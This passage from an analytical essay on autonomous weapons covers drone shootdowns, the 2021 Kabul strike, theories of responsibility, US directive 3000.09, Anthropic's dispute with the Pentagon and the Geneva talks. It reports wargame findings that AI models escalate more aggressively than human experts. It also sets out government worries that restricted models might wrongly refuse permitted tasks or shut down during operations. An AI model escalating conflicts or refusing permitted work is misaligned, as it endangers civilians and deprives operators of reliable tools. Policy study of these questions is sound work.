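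*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, it found that models can be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices change with the scenario. Their own study has no human answers for comparison, though these would help. It also gave the models no option to ask for more information, which is often the best response to an uncertain alarm.

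War games are better evidence about the models themselves. A model's answers in a realistic game show what kind of advice an army may get from it, as long as the army uses the same version, instructions and data.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Uncrewed weapons may also make escalation less likely, because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him 150 people could die, although he later said he had never given final approval. According to DW, he called the strikes "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

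Trump said a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". He also found it "hard to believe it was intentional", according to statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace. Iran said it had held fire on a nearby American aircraft with 35 people aboard, according to WOAI (2019), a Texas radio station. If so, both governments treated shooting down a drone as less serious than shooting down a crewed aircraft.

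The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found a similar contrast between two events in 2015. Russia publicly ignored the incident when Turkey destroyed a Russian drone that October. A month later, after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes a different response from losing a crewed aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after an invented country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams heard that it was a drone, and three that it was a similar aircraft whose four crew members had died. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, while all three of the others did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would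 have put all three teams that proposed strikes in the crewed group only one time in 35. A separate survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

This is better evidence about cause than the games without a comparison group. But there were only seven teams, and the players were advising a commander rather than deciding as a president would. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated attacks on drones could lead to a stronger response.

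However, in a later talk described in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026), he argued that drones also lower the threshold for using force, which makes conflicts more frequent but usually less intense. If removing the crew made each incident 80% less likely to escalate but made incidents five times as common, the total risk of escalation would stay the same.

Whether a country shows restraint after an attack also depends on what the weapon hits and whether a person decides on the reply. If an uncrewed boat mistakenly fires at another uncrewed boat, the other side's leaders may well choose not to retaliate. They are less likely to hold back if it hits a ferry or a crewed warship. If the second boat fires back automatically, the fighting may spread to a crewed ship before any leader can choose restraint, whereas Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019.

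### Brakes on escalation

A delay before automated return fire would stop the fast route to escalation at its second step. Navies could still let their systems shoot down an incoming missile at once, because destroying the missile need not kill anyone. But an officer would have to confirm the attack before the systems could fire at the ship or boat that launched it. The exception for missiles would have to be narrow, since the Patriot battery in 2003 mistook a crewed jet for one. A delay gives the enemy time for a second shot, which may be too dangerous for a ship with 300 sailors on board. It is much less dangerous when the boat under fire has no crew, so uncrewed boats are the best place to introduce the delay.

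Leaders can use a hotline once they know that something has gone wrong. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A call takes far longer than an automated exchange of fire, so it can help only if the weapons have already stopped or an officer can stop them during the call. The other side must also answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Because a claimed accident may look like a trick, the caller should offer a step that the other side can observe, such as withdrawing the remaining boats.

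An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems could make the first error less likely. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised, among other things, not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the fighter's actions would have broken the agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Other rules require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout.

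Tom Shugart, a former American submarine commander, tested possible new rules in a wargame with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the game, in which the United States and China sent large numbers of uncrewed vessels and aircraft into a crisis in the South China Sea. The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart argues that they would give up little, because the United States would probably program its systems to follow such rules anyway, and that public rules would pressure China.

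Such rules could set minimum distances, forbid uncrewed vessels from aiming weapons at others, and require each side to report an accidental shot immediately. Each side can see whether a boat keeps its distance but not whether its software will return fire automatically, so a promise to keep a person in that decision would be hard to verify. The United States could still benefit from keeping that promise even if China did not. If a Chinese boat fired by mistake, the American boat would not fire back until an officer had looked at the evidence, which would give the Chinese commander time to stop his other boats.

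## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and the question of who is responsible

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. People flew the drone, interpreted the video, chose the target and gave the order, and they had hours to do it. The strike shows how much accountability there was for a fatal mistake when people controlled every step, which makes it a baseline for judging autonomous weapons.

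### Eight hours of watching

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US forces in the region, described what followed in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In 36 hours his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K. Ahmadi's Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., and the drones followed it for the rest of the day.

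The New York Times later sued for 66 pages of the military's first investigation. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) compares what analysts believed with what Ahmadi was doing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* also explains why the bag mattered.

| What the Americans saw | What they concluded | The likely explanation |
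|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi collected a computer bag | It resembled the one in the airport bombing | He was picking up his employer's laptop |
| Men carefully loaded the boot | The cargo was explosives | He was taking water home to his family |
| The car took an "erratic route" | The driver was avoiding surveillance | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Someone shut the gate behind the car | He was part of the plot | Ahmadi had come home |
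| A large fireball followed the missile | The car had contained explosives | A propane tank behind the car caught fire |

McKenzie maintained that ISIS-K used the compound, while the Times identified it as the home of Ahmadi's boss. There was a real threat nearby. The day after the strike, attackers fired rockets at the airport from another white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound.

At 4:51 in the afternoon Ahmadi pulled into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. By one participant's account, new intelligence had just indicated that the attack would not come until the following day, but the team was afraid of losing the car. It fired two minutes later. It had set the missile to explode inside the vehicle and believed there were no civilians in the courtyard. A later review found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. A CIA drone's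 camera also picked up children moments before the impact. The military's drone crews could tell the strike team what they noticed only through a text chat.

McKenzie said this was "not a rushed strike", but he also said his forces had no time to study the normal pattern of life around the target. They had watched one car for eight hours but spent very little time finding out who lived at the house. As on the Vincennes, people interpreted new information to fit what they already believed, which psychologists call confirmation bias. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for evidence that the driver was innocent.

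The strike was meant to protect evacuees as well as troops. But if the attack was a day away, the drones could have kept following the car. They might have lost it in traffic, and the team avoided that risk by exposing everyone in the courtyard to a missile.

### From "righteous strike" to "mistake"

Within 20 minutes of the strike, members of the team learned that analysts had seen possible civilian casualties. Within three hours, analysts had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Yet that day Central Command's spokesman said the military had "no indications" of civilian casualties, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Three days later General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, called the strike "righteous" and said he believed the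 team had followed its procedures correctly, Good Morning America reported.

On 10 September the Times published evidence that Ahmadi had been carrying water. An American official still told NPR's *Reports* (2021) that Central Command considered the target legitimate and was unsure only whether the driver had joined the plot willingly. A week later McKenzie called the strike a mistake, apologised and said he was "fully responsible".

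Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had been directly involved in the strike. His full report is secret. A one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication, and finds no violation of the law of war. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), Said called the failure an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people and said none of them had been criminally negligent.

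He left discipline to the chain of command. In December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved the recommendations of two senior generals, who had proposed no punishments (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). The Pentagon's spokesman said there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability (Inquirer News, 2021, *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike*).

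Human control therefore led to an admission after 19 days, an apology, and an explanation based on sworn testimony from people who could describe what they had believed. The families in Minab have received less from the Pentagon, which has not published its inquiry there. But the general who accepted full responsibility for the Kabul strike faced no consequences, and nobody outside the government can test the finding that the strike was lawful.

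One argument for punishing no one is that officers who expect punishment for an honest error may hide the next one. Another is that it would be unfair to single out one analyst for a belief the whole team shared. These arguments are weaker for the officials who told the public that the strike had succeeded, because some of their colleagues already knew about the children.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

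Suppose that a weapon had picked out the Corolla by itself. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly answer for such a death, a problem now known as the responsibility gap. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his reasoning. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot did this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates to take the pilot's place:

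- The designers built the machine to learn and to act in ways they could not predict, so they did not control what it did.
- The commander sent it on a mission but did not order this attack, and an officer is not to blame for every subordinate who disobeys.
- The machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer. If it could, its life would probably matter morally too, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would spare nobody.

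Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for each killing in war, and concludes that armies may not use a weapon that will regularly kill without anyone being responsible.

His argument is about a machine independent enough to resemble a disobedient soldier, and the autonomous weapons in use today are not that independent. The Patriot battery that fired at a British jet applied criteria that engineers had written, and the drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia was searching for propane tanks because people had trained it to. It is fairly easy to identify the people who made those choices, but much harder to convict them of a crime or win a lawsuit against them.

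### What the law requires of each candidate

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) describes a legal responsibility gap that does not depend on machines having reasons of their own. A crime normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. An autonomous weapon can carry out the act but has no guilty mind, and the people involved may not have one either.

The operator is directly responsible if he activates the weapon in order to kill civilians. Human Rights Watch thinks international criminal law would hold him responsible in few other cases, because he does not know which target the weapon will select. Weak oversight also makes it harder to prove what he knew, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds may never see the evidence that it is a civilian. A rule against recklessness could cover someone who knows that the system makes serious mistakes and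 still approves its targets without looking. But lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, as they did over Minab.

A commander can also be guilty of failing to control others. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, prosecutors must show that a subordinate committed a crime, that the commander knew or had reason to know of it, that he had effective control over the subordinate, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crime. Human Rights Watch finds a problem with each requirement when the subordinate is an autonomous weapon. A machine cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, and punishing it is pointless. The commander may lack warning, since it is unclear whether one robot's error gives him reason to expect the same from every robot with the same software. He may also be unable to stop an attack if it happens too fast or the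 radio link fails.

These difficulties arise largely from treating the weapon as a soldier. A court can judge an artillery officer's decision to fire without treating the shell as a subordinate that committed a crime. It could likewise examine a commander's decision to use an autonomous weapon, including where he sent it and what he knew about its errors. Human Rights Watch argues that he would still be unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. That may be true of the first failure, but it is much less convincing if he had read test results showing that the weapon mistook one bus in twenty for a troop carrier. He would also have known when he launched the weapon whether he could call it back.

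Programmers make some of the most important choices, but they make them long before the attack. Afonso Seixas Nunes (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, argues that a programmer who prepares a weapon for a mission, foresees that it may break the law of war and accepts that risk should be liable if it does. He bases this partly on the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. His proposal would require reviving *dolus eventualis*, a standard of guilt that covers people who foresee a harmful result and go ahead anyway. Every competent engineer foresees some chance of error, so the standard needs a limit on how much risk a programmer may accept. Guilt would also be hard to prove where many people wrote the code and each of them, like the operator, can blame someone else.

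Victims could try suing the manufacturer, since a civil suit does not require proof of a crime. Human Rights Watch focuses on American law because the United States is unusually friendly to lawsuits and a leading developer of these weapons. Even there, a military contractor is generally immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Contractors also share the government's immunity for combat. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, American courts applied this combat immunity to block a claim against the manufacturer of the ship's air defence system.

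Even if manufacturers had no immunity, a family would have to show that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death does not prove a defect, because the law permits some attacks that kill civilians. Courts may also weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Human Rights Watch expects manufacturers to count the safety of friendly troops as a benefit, so they could defend a design in court by citing a feature that moves danger from soldiers to civilians.

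The state is the easiest responsible party to identify, because the acts of its armed forces are legally its own. Human Rights Watch accepts this but wants individuals to answer as well. But a state is responsible only if those acts broke a rule. In another chapter of the same book, Diego Mauri explains that the duty to take precautions is a duty of reasonable care, so an "honest and reasonable" mistake does not break it. A claims commission that examined Ethiopia's bombing of civilian sites in Eritrea treated some errors as tragic but not unlawful, and the Pentagon took the same view of the Kabul strike. In American courts, the government is immune from claims over combat and events abroad, which also stopped claims by the families of those killed on Iran Air 655.

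Weak oversight makes it harder to convict the operator but easier to find fault with the state. A government cannot easily call its mistake reasonable if it gave one person 20 seconds to check a target or used a weapon it had not tested in towns. Proving such failures requires access to the government's test results and procedures, and Mauri adds that the weapon must be able to produce an explanation that people can understand. Otherwise investigators may be unable to tell whether reasonable care would have prevented the error.

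### The moral crumple zone

When an accident involves a complicated system, the public often blames the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator absorbs the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, accounts of the operators' errors drew attention away from automation that had limited what they could understand or do.

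The officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 fits her description well, because the battery was in automatic mode and launched on an order to get ready. The operator who shot down Flight PS752 fits it less well. Canadian investigators did not accept his errors as a sufficient explanation, but Iran says he fired without permission, which would make him more than a scapegoat.

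Requiring a person to approve each strike can therefore give the public someone to blame without protecting civilians. An officer who must approve 100 targets an hour will make mistakes, and each will be recorded as his decision. How much blame he deserves depends on what he could have found out and whether he had the authority to refuse.

In Kabul, by contrast, no low-ranking analyst took the blame, because Said attributed the deaths to a process that involved many people. This was probably fairer than picking a scapegoat, but it meant that no one answered for the process. The people who design a process and decide how many analysts it needs and who can interrupt a strike usually have more control over its failures than the person at the screen.

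### Simpson and Müller on tolerated failure

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's responsibility gap by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child may be too young to bear full responsibility for a killing, but the adults who armed him are responsible for it. Likewise, they argue, officers and politicians who send out a machine that lacks the necessary competence are responsible for what it does.

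Simpson and Müller accept that a different gap could exist. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and floods, and society does not demand a bridge that can survive anything. An engineer who uses bad concrete is to blame if the bridge collapses. If everyone did their job and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". Some products can be judged against it only across many cases. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations do not show that anyone did wrong.

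Applied to weapons, this means that some civilian deaths could be tragic without being anybody's fault. The authors imagine a permitted rate of one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. They set two conditions:

1. The risk to enemy civilians must be lower than the risk they would face from an all-human force.
2. It must also be as low as technology can feasibly make it.

The first condition is that a civilian faces less risk from forces that include autonomous weapons than from human forces. The paper compares this to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers still gain if they are less likely to drown than before. The paper accepts that soldiers may gain more safety than civilians do, as long as civilians gain some. It rejects the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own troops, so its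 position is stricter than Kasher and Yadlin's.

The first condition depends heavily on which human force we compare the weapon with. A drone that killed fewer civilians than the Russian pilots over Kherson would pass, even though those pilots were hunting civilians. A sensible baseline would be a careful force that obeys the law. The comparison must also cover risk over the whole war, not just in one attack, because more frequent attacks can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate weapon.

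An average can also hide an increase in some people's risk. Simpson and Müller suggest that autonomous weapons in Syria could look for pick-up trucks carrying heavy guns. Suppose such a weapon spares most people but sometimes mistakes a farmer's load for a gun.

| Group | People | Risk of death before | Deaths before | Risk of death after | Deaths after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick-up drivers | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
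| Other civilians | 990,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1 in 25,000 | about 40 |
| All civilians | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 1 in 20,000 | about 50 |

The weapon saves about 50 lives but makes the drivers ten times more likely to die. Simpson and Müller should not approve it, though someone who cared only about the total would. They argue that whoever imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person, and they object to lowering the danger for many people by raising it for a few. Their theory protects civilians more than the phrase "tolerated failure" suggests. It also requires evidence that armies rarely collect, including how dangerous the weapon is for particular groups.

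The comparison with bridges and drugs is weakest on who sets the limit. A drug regulator answers to a public that includes the patients, but a defence ministry that licenses a weapon answers to citizens whose soldiers the weapon protects. The people who may die from the weapon's errors live in another country and cannot vote. Simpson and Müller want national and international regulation for this reason, but do not explain why a powerful state would regulate strictly.

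The political theorist Pablo Kalmanovitz argues in *Judgment, Liability and the Risks of Riskless Warfare* (2016) that autonomous weapons need not leave a responsibility gap, because people design, test and deploy them, and the law can hold those people liable for carelessness. He is more worried that states will choose not to create such liability. Casualties among a state's own soldiers bring political pressure at home, and riskless warfare removes much of it. If foreign victims also have no way to make a claim, commanders and manufacturers have less reason to spend money making weapons safer for civilians. On this view, governments could close the gap, but those with the most advanced weapons have the least incentive to do so.

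### Making states pay without proof of fault

Simpson and Müller accept that a drug company may owe compensation to the few patients injured by a useful medicine, even if the company did nothing wrong. Some lawyers would apply the same idea to war. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts" (a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation), which would require a state to pay for civilian harm it causes in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. Crootof argues that the law of war has always lacked a remedy for civilians harmed by lawful attacks, so the problem is older than autonomous weapons.

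Mauri makes a narrower proposal that he calls "killer pays", after the principle that a polluter pays for environmental damage. If a state used an autonomous weapon unlawfully or carelessly, the ordinary rules of state responsibility would apply. If the state took proper care and the weapon still hit a protected person or object, the state would have to compensate the victims. He would put this in a treaty with testing standards and a claims commission to which victims could apply directly.

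His model is the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects. A state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. If two satellites collide in orbit, liability depends on fault, because both owners chose a dangerous activity. Civilians near an autonomous weapon are in the same position as people under a falling satellite, since they did not choose the danger.

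The convention's record also suggests that such a treaty might not work well. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the two governments settled the matter by diplomacy, and the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada had claimed without expressly accepting liability under the convention. Individual victims cannot use the convention's procedure, but Mauri's treaty would let them bring claims. He also admits that the first states to use autonomous weapons may refuse to join his treaty.

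Human Rights Watch objects that compensating victims does not hold anyone accountable. When a state pays without a finding of fault, no one is condemned, and a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. Mauri replies that carelessness would still count as a violation. This answers the objection only if victims can prove carelessness, and a state would have good reason to pay quickly, call the death unavoidable and withhold its records.

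Payments could still encourage care if they were large enough. Suppose that another hour of watching a target costs $20,000 and reduces the expected number of wrongful deaths by 0.05. A government that considered only money would pay for the hour if each death cost it more than:

$20,000 ÷ 0.05 = $400,000

If the state had to pay only $10,000 for each death, it would save money by skipping the check. Crootof's broader plan would also charge a state for harm it caused while lawfully defending people from attack. That might discourage some wars worth fighting, although the government could bear the financial loss instead of the bereaved families.

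Mauri's narrower plan could weaken human oversight. The treaty would entitle the survivors to compensation if an autonomous weapon had killed Ahmadi and his relatives despite proper care, but not for the same honest mistake by the people who actually chose the target. A government could therefore avoid liability by having an officer approve each target in a few seconds. Crootof's proposal would not create this incentive, because the family's claim would not depend on whether a person or a machine had selected the car.

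## Limits on use: the US directive, company terms and the Geneva talks

Governments and one company have tried to decide in advance what weapons may do without human involvement. The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, the AI company Anthropic set limits on what military customers could do with its models, and states have spent years in Geneva discussing international rules.

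None of these limits applied to the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, but it is a good case for judging them. The drone had no radio link, and its software was meant to find propane tanks at a petrol station, but it hit an apartment building on the way. A useful limit would have kept civilian fuel tanks out of its target profile, or kept an experimental drone away from the city.

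### What "appropriate" judgment means

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the old version nor the new one explains what level is appropriate or who decides. It also noted that the revision replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will".

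The directive's requirement of "appropriate" human judgment is vague because a fixed rule would not suit every weapon. There is often time for a person to approve a drone's strike on parked vehicles, but not to approve each shot from a gun that has two seconds to stop a missile. But the wording sets no minimum level of human judgment to protect civilians. A commander who chooses a target profile and an area before launch could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes it.

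Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop. The current version still defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how such weapons can be approved.

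### The senior review and its exceptions

The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before development starts. Before the military fields it, the same group must approve it again, with the head of acquisition in place of the head of research. They look for realistic testing and a design that limits attacks to the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it has to stop the attack or ask an operator.

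The directive exempts some weapons from this review:

- weapons that attack only targets a person has selected
- supervised systems that defend a crewed base or vessel against a sudden or massed attack, if the targets are objects and not people
- supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, with the same restriction on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

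Cyber weapons fall outside the directive altogether, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains.

The exemption for crewed bases and vessels probably covers Patriot's automatic mode, which contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003. The exemption for uncrewed vessels, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is harder to justify because there is no crew on board to protect. If a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker, the fishermen die to protect a machine. Luban's ratio divides the danger added to civilians by the danger that soldiers avoid, and here the second number may be zero. Some uncrewed vessels do protect sailors elsewhere, for instance by searching for mines, but the Pentagon could have required a review to establish that.

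The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, but not the separate legal check on the weapon, when the military need is urgent. Urgent needs arise mostly in wartime, when developers have the least time for testing.

An American unit that wanted a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would need the full review, because the drone selects its own target and does not defend anything. Testers would have had a good chance of discovering that it could not steer around buildings, but with a waiver the unit might have flown it anyway. The review would not have addressed the choice of a petrol station, because the commander decides where to send an approved weapon. Only the law of war and the commander's willingness to obey it would have protected the people there.

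The directive would have done even less to protect the school in Minab, where officers approved a target mislabelled in a database. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that Pentagon policy should treat targeting software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can select and attack targets through the drones it commands. This would close a gap, but the proposed definition covers only software that acts without further human intervention, so a program whose targets an officer approves in 20 seconds would not count.

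### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no public report of a finished update had appeared by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest known version.

The memorandum could make the directive looser or stricter. It tells agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone in flight if it has no link to its operator. If the Pentagon applied the definition to each weapon in flight, the new rule would be stricter than the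 directive's requirement for "appropriate" judgment. Such a drone would meet the requirement if officers only had to study the results afterwards and fix the software.

Senator Ruben Gallego questioned the "compressed" timetable in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies, but foreign civilians have no senator to raise such questions for them.

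According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep lethal force under human authority. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July. A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive by itself.

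Rules on military AI also need staff to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In February 2026, the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion, and the contrast suggests that oversight is a lower priority. The division does not carry out the directive's senior reviews, so these figures do not show that the reviews are careless.

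### Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow use of its models for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating the company a risk to the national security supply chain, telling every federal agency to stop using its products, and barring defense contractors from doing any business with it.

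In a public statement, Anthropic argued that current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. It accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. It also said the Pentagon had not taken up its offer to work together on making them more reliable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that a private company cannot keep deciding such questions in the long term, and that Congress should set the limits.

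Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But a person who writes a target profile months before an attack is involved in some sense, and the directive permits weapons that attack without further approval. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse such terms, which can lead to dangerous oversights when the military deploys a weapon.

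The government's main argument was that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk. Unlike a supplier, elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights. The government also feared that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation. If that happened while the model was helping to defend a base, soldiers or civilians could die.

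Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection alone is weak evidence, because a military could refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still have strict rules of its own. How the Pentagon rewrites the directive will be stronger evidence.

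### Two courts and an undecided petition

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, Anthropic's model, and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

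On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would. The company remains shut out of military contracts.

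Neither ruling decided whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets near civilians. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court left that decision to Hegseth, holding that balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

### What a supplier's terms can achieve

A company knows its model's failures better than most customers do, so its refusal to supply the model for a particular use can be a warning. The refusal may also delay that use while the customer looks for another supplier. But it limits only that company's products. Anthropic's terms did not stop the military from using Claude in Maven, the targeting system that American forces used in Iran, where people approved the strikes. Most of the civilians killed by mistake in Gaza and Iran died in strikes that people had approved, not in attacks by fully autonomous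 weapons.

Such terms would have had no effect in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone's developers did not need a large language model or permission from a company that makes one.

The June memorandum makes it riskier for other American suppliers to set similar limits. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy and allows exceptions of up to a year.

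A company with a remote switch could stop a system during a battle. The government could reasonably ban such switches and still accept written conditions agreed before the sale, because a court could settle disputes over those conditions afterwards. However, a model trained to refuse certain tasks might mistake a permitted task for a forbidden one and refuse it, so a written condition avoids the danger of interruption during a battle only if the company does not also build the condition into the model.

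### What the Geneva experts wrote

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. The group also agreed that states should limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack where the law requires it.

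The experts' text of September 2026 is built from the same elements: prohibitions, limits on targets, area and duration, and human control. These limits work by reducing how many civilian objects a weapon can encounter. Let d be the number of civilian objects resembling the target that it meets per square kilometre per hour, A the area, T the time and e the chance that it mistakes one for a target. If an army launches enough weapons to attack everything they classify as a target, then:

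expected wrongful attacks = d × A × T × e

The figures below are invented.

| Mission | d | Area (km²) | Hours | e | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
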